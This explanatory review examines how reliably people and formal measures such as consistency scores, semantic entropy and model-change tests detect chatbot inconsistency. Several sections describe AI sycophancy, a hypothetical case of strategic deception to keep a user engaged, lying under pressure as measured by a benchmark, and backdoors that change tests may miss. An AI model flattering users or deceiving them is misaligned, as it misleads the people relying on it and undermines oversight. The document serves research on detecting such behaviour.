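# How reliably people detect inconsistency and misbehaviour in conversations with language models

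## What counts as misbehaviour, and how is a judge's reliability measured?

A chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages by running a language model, a statistical system that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. People who use chatbots often form an informal impression, unaided and while reading or chatting, that the model's behaviour is normal or off. Researchers and developers examine the same behaviour with formal measures, which are fixed procedures that turn a model's outputs into a score or test result and give the same kind of result whoever runs them. Testing whether the informal impressions deserve trust requires knowing what a person might be detecting and how to score how well they detect it.

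In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot when to plant out tomatoes in her town. The reply is chatty and recommends mid-May, after the last frost. She asks about soil and watering for a while, then mentions that her neighbour always plants in early April. The next reply recommends early April in short, formal sentences, and she feels that something is wrong with it.

Several things could explain this. The May date may have been right and the April date sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The May date may have been the mistake. She may have mentioned a greenhouse while asking about soil, in which case both answers are fine. The change may have been chance, since the software picks words partly at random and another run might have produced May again. Or the service may have switched her to a smaller model because she reached a usage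 limit. Her feeling fits all of these about equally well, and only some of them are misbehaviour, meaning conduct a user would object to if they saw it.

### What a person might be detecting

The most obvious fault is a false statement. Checking whether the May date is right requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as the town's frost records. But a reply can mislead without containing a false sentence. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", their term for technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Of the 50 benchmarks (standard test sets for models) they surveyed, all test fabrication, nine test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion. A study that scores human judges against true-or-false labels therefore leaves out much of what a user might reasonably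 object to.

Self-contradiction can be identified from the transcript alone. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) classes it separately from factual error and notes how hard it is to find without checks across turns. The definition in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), from Potts and Sudhof, requires that the model reverse an earlier statement without acknowledging the change, so a reply that openly withdraws an earlier date is a correction. Two conflicting replies can't both be true, but the conflict doesn't show which one is false. A model that gives the same wrong date every time doesn't contradict itself. More broadly, inconsistency also includes conflicts with a model's instructions and with its answers to the same question asked again. Formal consistency scores automate such checks. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example,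 a second language model answers yes or no to whether a line contradicts the speaker's stated background.

Drift, a gradual change in tone, character or quality, has to be judged against a baseline, such as how the same model replies at the start of a conversation or in comparable conversations, because no outside fact can confirm it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports an unusual baseline, taken from the model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it produces a reply. In all three models tested, the activations stayed close to the usual assistant pattern in coding and writing conversations, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. On this evidence, a user who senses a change in the model's character is more likely to be right after an hour of emotional talk than while fixing a spreadsheet formula.

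Sometimes the underlying system has changed, which isn't misbehaviour in itself but may cause some. The company has a record of such changes. Outsiders can rerun old questions and compare the replies, but few users kept the old replies. Researchers get round this problem by using a frozen model, a version known not to change over the period studied. If people complain that it has got worse, an update to the model can't be the reason.

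*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) treats sycophancy as a causal claim that, given the same content, the model would have answered differently had the user taken the opposite stance. To test this, the gardener would have to repeat the conversation, this time saying that her neighbour plants in June, and see whether the recommended date moves to June. Her first conversation alone can't show whether the model was sycophantic, because it is rational for a model to revise its answer in response to new evidence or a good argument, and a neighbour's long habit is arguably weak evidence about the local frost.

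The case is clearer when the user adds no content. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues on an earlier generation of models, in which a bare "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven classification tasks. However, even the formal measure is sensitive to wording. The same literature review cites work in which turning a user's assertion into a question substantially changed the amount of sycophancy measured.

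Deception requires the most evidence to establish. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The output is identical in each case, so Shi and colleagues call it strategic deception only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a means to that objective, and selects the output on that basis. Researchers look for such evidence by varying the incentive to deceive, reading the model's written reasoning, comparing stated intentions with later actions, and probing its internal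 states.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from factual error. Ren and colleagues put a model under pressure to make a false statement, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. They treat consistent neutral answers as the model's belief, while acknowledging the debate over whether models truly "believe" anything. They score a lie if the statement made under pressure differs from that belief, and an inaccuracy if the belief differs from the facts, so a model can do either without the other. Their hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automated pipeline 86.4% of the time, so some individual verdicts may be wrong.

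Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically induces false beliefs as deception, whatever produced it, while Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it was intended to mislead. The choice of definition affects how people's judgments are scored. A user who complains that a chatbot lied may be right that the statement was false but have no grounds for claiming intent, because an ordinary chat doesn't include the neutral questions or varied incentives needed to test for it. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, motives or understanding to a machine, makes it easy to assume intent anyway.

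### Why replies vary when nothing is wrong

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, distinct texts made up about 99% of the runs. At zero, the figure was 24% for one model and 9% for the other. These figures treat a harmless paraphrase the same as a reversal of meaning, so they are a poor measure of how often the meaning changed.

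Replies can vary even at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. The company sampled 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects that order, so other people's traffic can change the wording of a reply. When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

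Such forks usually make no important difference. In a typical case from *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment on an economics exam, DeepSeek's R1 model received the same problem twice and produced the same correct answer with two differently worded derivations. R1 accepts a temperature setting, but the setting has no effect. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences early in a reply can lead to a different chain of reasoning and reduce accuracy, especially in models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

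The conversation so far is also part of the input. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), performance on six kinds of task fell by 39% on average when simulated users revealed what they wanted over several turns instead of all at once. Most of the loss came from lower reliability, meaning a wider gap between a model's best and worst runs, and less of it came from a decline in the best runs. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in 17 models on clinical questions when the possible answers were presented one after another. A worse answer is a fault for the person who receives it, but it isn't a sign that the model has changed, because the same version would have done better in a fresh chat.

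Companies also place a system prompt, a block of text that steers the model's behaviour and that the user never sees, ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic periodically updates this text in its Claude apps, according to its *System prompts* documentation, but the updates don't apply to the API, the channel through which programmers use the model directly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 22 January 2026 describe a system prompt update that made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. A user who noticed a warmer tone that week would have detected a real change, but it came from the system prompt rather than a new model.

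Product settings also vary, so two people using the same model may get quite different replies. Users can adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji, and OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes how these settings work alongside custom instructions and saved memories. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a slider, introduced in August 2026, that sets how much thought goes into each response. Under a March 2026 policy, ChatGPT switched paying users to a smaller model when they reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. That same month, OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models and continued old conversations on their successors, so one chat could contain replies from two models.

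Companies change their models and products often, sometimes by accident. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, and observed that even subtle changes of tone can trigger backlash. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paid and free users had different versions of GPT-6 in ordinary chat. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally lowered the thinking time for one setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and restored it on 4 February. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes that made its coding product's replies worse but did not affect the API. The company found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

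### Scoring a judge against known faults

Because replies vary even when none is faulty, the number of faults a judge catches means little on its own. A judge who flags every reply will catch every fault. Measuring reliability therefore requires both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty replies that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound replies that the judge flags. The probability that a flagged reply is faulty also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all replies that are faulty.

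Suppose 5% of 1,000 replies are faulty, and a judge has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty replies | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound replies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the judge's 125 flags, 30 (24%) are correct. The judge is six times as likely to flag a faulty reply as a sound one, but sound replies are so common that the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers the faults it catches. If half the replies were faulty, 86% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the judge classifies 88.5% of the replies correctly, while someone who never flagged anything would score 95%.

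Sensitivity, or d-prime, separates how well a judge tells faulty from sound replies from how readily the judge complains. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception. Imagine that each reply arouses some amount of suspicion. Faulty replies arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The judge flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion. D-prime is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formula:

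d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the judge above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d-prime is about 1.5. A judge who flags faulty and sound replies at the same rate has a d-prime of zero.

If the same person grows more suspicious and lowers the criterion until the hit rate reaches 90%, with sensitivity unchanged, the false alarm rate rises to 40%. Among the 1,000 replies, the judge now catches 45 of the 50 faults but raises 425 flags, of which about 11% are correct. A report that users "caught 90% of the errors" could describe this result. Overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, can instead raise the criterion so high that few faults lead to a complaint.

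### When there is no answer key

Often nobody knows for certain which replies are faulty, so researchers ask two or more people to rate the same set. When faults are rare, raw agreement makes the raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters each label 90% of replies "consistent" at random. Both will say "consistent" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and "inconsistent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time with no skill.

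Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When raters agree on 82% of replies and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is 0. If they agreed on 91%, it would be 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes two obstetricians who classified 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agreed on 17, or 85%. Given how often each said "abnormal", chance alone would have produced 52% agreement, so kappa was 0.69. Their raw agreement was only three percentage points higher than that of the random raters, whose kappa was 0.

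Vanbelle and colleagues also recommend measuring agreement separately for each category. The random raters agree on 90% of their "consistent" verdicts but only 10% of their "inconsistent" ones, which are the ones that matter. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that there are several versions of kappa. The one above is Cohen's, which estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict. A version that calculates chance agreement as if raters tossed a fair coin gives the same two random raters 0.64. No version measures correctness, since two people who believe the same confident falsehood still agree.

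### Noticing, judging when asked, and choosing

Studies of whether people can detect a fault give them quite different tasks. In unprompted noticing, a person is busy with something else, and the study measures whether they notice the fault. In prompted judging, a researcher shows the person a reply and asks whether it is faulty. In forced choice, the person sees two replies, knows that one is faulty, and has to pick it.

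Forced choice makes judges look most reliable, because they know that one reply is faulty and don't have to decide how much suspicion justifies a flag. Under the standard assumptions, the judge with a d-prime of 1.5 would pick the faulty reply from a pair about 86% of the time. Reading replies one by one, the same judge, with the same ability, caught 60% of the faults, but only 24% of the flagged replies were faulty.

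The best evidence that the tasks can give different results comes from vision research. Nartker and colleagues had people compare the lengths of the two arms of a cross shown for a fifth of a second. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told everyone there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, 71% of people shown an extra object reported something unusual, as did 7.2% of people shown none. Nartker and colleagues calculated from these two rates that people used a conservative criterion, meaning they tended to say no when unsure.

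The same method can be used to study chatbots, but the percentages won't carry over because a chatbot's reply stays on the screen and the reader can go back to it. A person who reports nothing odd about a conversation may still have taken in some trace of the fault, which only a further question will bring out. Even Nartker's yes-or-no question told people there might have been something to see, and chatbot users in daily life get no such question. Users who don't complain may have missed the fault, or they may have seen it and not thought it worth mentioning. Researchers who collect only complaints can't tell these cases apart, and they can't calculate a false alarm rate unless someone also checks the conversations in which nothing was wrong.

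## How do formal measures detect inconsistency?

Formal measures can check every conversation, including those nobody complained about. They compare a reply with the rest of the conversation, with other answers to the same question, or with the replies of another version of the model. Most of them therefore need no answer key, which makes them easy to run but means they cannot show whether a reply is true.

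### Comparing the replies within a conversation

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* defines three consistency scores for models that play a person, such as a patient talking to a therapist. These models tend to slip out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression may turn cheerful after a few exchanges. The scores can also be calculated for an ordinary chatbot if its instructions replace the character description.

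All three scores rely on a model judge, meaning a language model that scores the outputs of another model. Write J(x, y) = 1 if the judge finds text y consistent with text x, and 0 if it doesn't. For the prompt-to-line score, the judge compares each of the T replies, r₁ to r_T, with the prompt P that describes the character:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t), summed over all T replies

If the description includes a fear of crowds and one reply in ten looks forward to a music festival, the score is 9/10.

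For the line-to-line score, the judge compares each reply from the second onwards with every earlier reply. One conflict is enough to mark the reply as inconsistent, which is why the formula takes the minimum:

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), summed from the second reply on, with the minimum over all earlier replies r_i

Suppose the gardener from the earlier example gets five replies. The first recommends mid-May, the next two deal with soil and watering, the fourth recommends early April, and the fifth is about fertiliser. The judge checks every reply after the first. Only the fourth contradicts an earlier reply, so the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the conversation scores 3/4.

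The question-and-answer score looks for changes that no single line states outright. A model writes K questions about the character, such as whether the patient is comfortable in crowds, and answers each from the description. After every turn it answers them again from the conversation so far, and the judge compares the two sets:

question-and-answer = (1/(T × K)) × Σ J(a_k, â_t,k), summed over all turns and questions

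Here a_k is the answer from the description and â_t,k is the answer from the conversation up to turn t. Five questions over four turns make 20 comparisons. If the patient seems to enjoy crowds from the third turn on, two comparisons fail, so the score is 0.90.

The same model can score very differently on different consistency measures. In open-ended conversation, a small Llama model averaged 0.99 on line-to-line consistency but 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency. Its replies agreed with one another but departed from the character it was supposed to play. A claim that a model is "consistent" therefore means little unless it specifies which text the model is consistent with.

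Line-to-line scoring also becomes more likely to flag a consistent reply by mistake as a conversation grows. The sixtieth reply is compared with 59 earlier ones. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent, a consistent sixtieth reply has a 45% chance of being marked inconsistent. Such errors are a concern because people's judgments only partly match the scores.

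### Asking the same question again

A user normally sees one answer and can't know what another run would have produced. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

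The procedure begins by sampling several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments. A language model then sorts them by meaning, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. The last step computes the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

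semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

In the simplest version, p_c is the share of samples in group c. If ten samples split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, however they were worded, and 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

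Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy by calculating its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. This equals the proportion of correct choices in a forced choice between a faulty and a sound reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. Under the standard assumptions, 0.79 corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.1.

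Long replies need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had software split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

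The grouping step can wrongly separate compatible answers. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### Comparing two versions of a model

When a company changes a model or how it runs one, it can give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare the replies. Some replies will differ by chance, so the comparison needs a limit on its false alarm rate, which is how often it finds a change when there is none. Researchers usually set this limit at 5%.

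Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, designed a test for changes that save money, such as storing the model's numbers at lower precision. Both versions answer the same benchmark questions. The test ignores every question that both got right or both got wrong, and counts the rest, which Kübler and colleagues call flips. Let b be the number of questions that only the old version got right, and c the number that only the new version got right. The test statistic is the share of flips that are losses:

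b / (b + c)

If the new version is no worse, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. For b losses and c gains, the test calculates the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least b times in b + c tosses, and raises an alarm if it is below 5%. If there are 60 losses and 40 gains on 1,000 questions, accuracy has dropped by two percentage points. The probability of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is 2.8%, so the test raises an alarm. With 55 losses and 45 gains, the probability is 18%, so the test raises no alarm.

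Comparing the versions question by question makes the test much more sensitive. According to Kübler and colleagues, treating the two accuracy figures as results from separate exams would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case. Flipped answers alone don't prove there is a problem. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, or moved it to different hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped because of rounding differences like those that Thinking Machines traced, but none of these harmless variants triggered the test.

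The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate as well as on the size of the drop. If the two-point drop above had come from 160 losses and 140 gains, a fair coin would match it about 14% of the time and there would be no alarm. The formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the test's power implies the following rule for an 80% chance of detection with false alarms at 5%:

questions needed ≈ 6.2 × flip rate / (drop in accuracy)²

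With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a five-point drop takes about 250 questions, and detecting a one-point drop takes about 6,200. Kübler and colleagues flagged a drop of 0.3 points in one large model with about 20,000 questions, of which 4% flipped. They combined results from several benchmarks in three ways and counted an alarm from any of the three. This rule guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 15%, and the rate was usually lower in simulations. They also found that nearly half the questions in one large benchmark never flipped in ten deliberately noisy runs, and that a tester could drop those questions with little loss.

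This test suits a single comparison. Someone who repeats it every week and stops at the first alarm will get too many false ones, since ten independent tests at 5% each have a 40% chance of producing at least one. An earlier method deals with this by turning the test into a bet. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, have a program score each version's reply from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts, then bets that it can tell the old version's scores from the new version's. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, which changes with each prompt:

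new wealth = previous wealth × (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε

The network's output, φ, is always between −0.5 and 0.5. If it is 0.1 for the old version's score and −0.1 for the new one's, wealth grows by 20%. If the values are reversed, wealth shrinks by 20%. The tolerance, ε, is zero in this example, so any change counts. A larger ε lets the tester ignore small differences, such as those caused by a different sampling setting.

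If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and raise an alarm at 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The number of prompts needed depends on how good the bets are. Wealth that grows steadily by 5% per prompt would reach 20 after 62 prompts, while growth of 1% would take 302.

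Richter and colleagues tried this on models whose safety training they had deliberately undone. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of cases even for the versions of Llama 3 that had changed least, and bigger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Both tests can detect only what their prompts and scores cover. Richter and colleagues warn that theirs may miss an isolated change such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. Their test also needs a program that can score the behaviour, and they consider scoring deception and fabrication this way an unsolved problem. Company evaluations have also missed real faults.

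### Stable mistakes

These measures can miss an error that a chatbot repeats consistently. If the right date is mid-May but the gardener's chatbot recommends early April every time she asks, in all ten samples, and both before and after an update, its line-to-line score is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0. Neither change test detects a change. Even Kübler and colleagues' test, which uses an answer key, would discard this question because both versions get it wrong.

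How much this matters depends on how often models repeat their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 extra answers to trivia and science questions and separated errors that were the same every time from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, in most cases worse than guessing. This is because a repeated error gets the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary and so get higher entropy. Among the Qwen and Llama models compared, larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones.

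*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on newer models, using seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, for 39% to 99% of the questions answered wrongly, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, giving an entropy of zero. For GPT-5.4, the standard measure's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. The study grouped answers by a numerical similarity score instead of checking whether each implied the other. This may group together answers that differ by a single digit, so the original procedure might do somewhat better. Still, the AUROC of 0.79 reported in 2024 is a poor guide to how well the method works now. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness depended on both the task and the model.

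A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer, a larger Llama model also gave that answer consistently in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding evidence from the second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer.

Mistakes can also become more stable as a text goes on. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabrication in a run with those immediately after it, in long replies from four Qwen3 models. The later ones had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a false claim is in the text, the model continues as if it were true, with less uncertainty. A detector that relies on the model's uncertainty is therefore most likely to catch the first fabrication and miss those built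 on it.

The same thing can happen over a whole conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn dialogues in which each turn updated something like a budget or a warehouse's stock and asked a question with an exact answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the scores changed as follows:

| Measure | What it checks | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
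| Accuracy | The answer against the correct one | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Agreement among three sampled answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Contradictions between neighbouring steps of reasoning | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Similarity of wording among three sampled replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Coherence fell slightly and stability rose while accuracy collapsed. Most of the accuracy was lost within 20 turns, and consistency rose for part of that time. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it without contradicting itself, and can do so the same way on every run. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.65 from turn 21 onwards, so the questions themselves didn't cause the collapse.

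GPT-4o-mini and the other two models in these dialogues are much less capable than current models. Şenol also tried a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for it to be used in the experiment. The size of the collapse is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots. The mechanism still applies to them, because neither the coherence score nor the stability score takes the correct answer into account.

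Şenol also calculated that one conversation reveals little about a decline in accuracy, even when every answer can be marked right or wrong. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time and a monitor checks its last 20 answers. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if accuracy drops by about 24 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces the detectable drop to about five points. A company can pool conversations this way, but a user usually has only one.

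### Repeatable judges

Similarly, a model judge that gives an answer the same score every time meets the definition of a formal measure but may be repeating a mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs. The judges' correlations with the human average were only 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen.

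Both judges' scores were too high, LLaMA's by 23 points on average and Qwen's by nearly 10. Their reliability also depended on the subject. LLaMA's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 for factual questions but at 0.03 for mathematics, where they were close to useless. The two judges' scores matched each other more closely than either matched the human ratings, so using a second judge as a check could have given false reassurance.

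All the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and Tiwari tested no large judges, so the figures shouldn't be applied to evaluations that use stronger judges. They do show that repeating a judge's verdict can't replace comparing it with independent ratings, and this applies to judges of any size.

### Justified changes

A measure that penalises change will sometimes penalise changes made for good reason. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its scores may count justified shifts in tone or perspective as faults. Even if the gardener's greenhouse explains the switch from May to April, a judge that sees only the two replies will still find different months in them.

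Unless the judge makes an allowance for corrections, the line-to-line formula also lowers a model's score as much for correcting an error as for repeating it. Suppose there was no greenhouse, the fourth reply was a mistake, and the fifth withdraws it and goes back to mid-May. Potts and Sudhof's definition would not count this open withdrawal as a contradiction. In the line-to-line formula, though, the fifth reply conflicts with the fourth, and the score falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The score would also have been 1/2 if the fifth reply had repeated the mistake, because it would then have conflicted with the first.

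Semantic entropy is a less reliable sign of fabrication when a question has several acceptable answers. One benchmark question in Pawar and colleagues' study asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four answers over repeated runs has high semantic entropy even though it hasn't made anything up.

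Tests for change can also flag improvements. In one of Richter and colleagues' trials, the new model was a better translator than the old one, and the test detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples. Kübler and colleagues' test avoids this by checking only whether losses outnumber gains. But it needs a score on which higher is clearly better, and users may not agree on which chatbot tone or personality is better.

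## Do people notice contradictions and switched answers?

People often disagree about whether a conversation is consistent, even when researchers ask them to judge that. They agree more when the fault is easy to define and see. When nobody tells them to look for faults, they can miss even a large change, such as one answer being replaced with another.

### Rating consistency on request

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* checked its consistency scores against human judgements. Thirty annotators first defined consistency in their own words and rated how important each of 15 statements was to it. They then rated 75 excerpts from conversations in which a language model played a student, a therapy patient or a partner in small talk, on a scale from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). The study counted ratings of 4 and above as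 "consistent" and the rest as "inconsistent", and calculated how often two annotators gave the same label.

In the study's tables, pairs of people agreed 72.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement. The model judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with people 80.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55.

The study's running text gives different figures for the same comparisons, with 69.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.06 between people, and 76.7% and 0.40 between the judge and people. A kappa of 0.06 would mean that people agreed hardly more than expected by chance. The tables also pair 49.6% agreement with a kappa of 0.504 for small talk, which is impossible if both numbers describe the same verdicts, because kappa can't exceed raw agreement. The exact values therefore deserve little weight, but both sets of figures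 show modest agreement between people, and more between the judge and people.

People agreed with each other about equally poorly in therapy conversations (kappa 0.26), lessons (0.24) and small talk (0.21), although the researchers suggest that consistency is more subjective in therapy, where much depends on emotional nuance. The judge did agree with people somewhat less in therapy than in lessons. People agreed with each other more (0.50) on items about question-and-answer consistency, perhaps because a specific question about the character narrows down what to compare.

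People agreed much better about echoing, a fault in which one of two models in a conversation takes over the other's role. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) gives the example of a model playing a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning and wants help. On its next turn, the client asks its helper, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it tells the helper, "I'm here for you." Two trained annotators read whole conversations, with the speakers clearly labelled and a description of the client on the screen, and marked a conversation as echoing if any message belonged to the other speaker's role. They agreed on 92.0% of the 200 conversations they both read, with a kappa of 0.72.

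The sharper definition probably helped, but the training and the description on the screen may have helped too. A clear definition isn't always enough. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026), five people marked ten kinds of behaviour in 36 conversations with 1,080 turns in total. Some of the conversations came from real meetings and debates, and GPT-4.1 simulated the others. The correlation between the annotators' counts for each conversation was 0.73 for interruptions but only 0.21 for logical contradictions, and the latter was not statistically significant.

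That study defined a contradiction fairly clearly, giving the example of a speaker who says that a remote control runs on a single AA battery and later that it needs two. But annotators can see an interruption where it happens, whereas to notice a contradiction they have to remember the earlier statement or go back to find it. Contradictions were also rare. The annotators marked an average of six turns out of 1,080, so a few misses could change the correlation a lot.

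In the same study, people rated the overall consistency of 54 conversations from 1 to 10, and these ratings correlated better, at 0.52. The ratings covered factual errors and needless repetition as well as contradictions. Still, people seem able to share an impression that a conversation is inconsistent without agreeing on which lines are at fault. A user's feeling that something is off may therefore be more reliable than their account of where it went wrong.

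### Is the model judge more accurate or only less noisy?

Model judges also agree with people more than people agree with each other on questions other than consistency. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, asked which of two hotel or restaurant booking conversations a user would find more satisfying. Two annotators compared each of 175 pairs. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19) and with two model judges 59.0% of the time on average (kappa 0.34). Some of this gap came from ties. The annotators answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, and the two judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Without ties, the annotators agreed with each other 65.1% of the time and with the judges 76.3% of the time.

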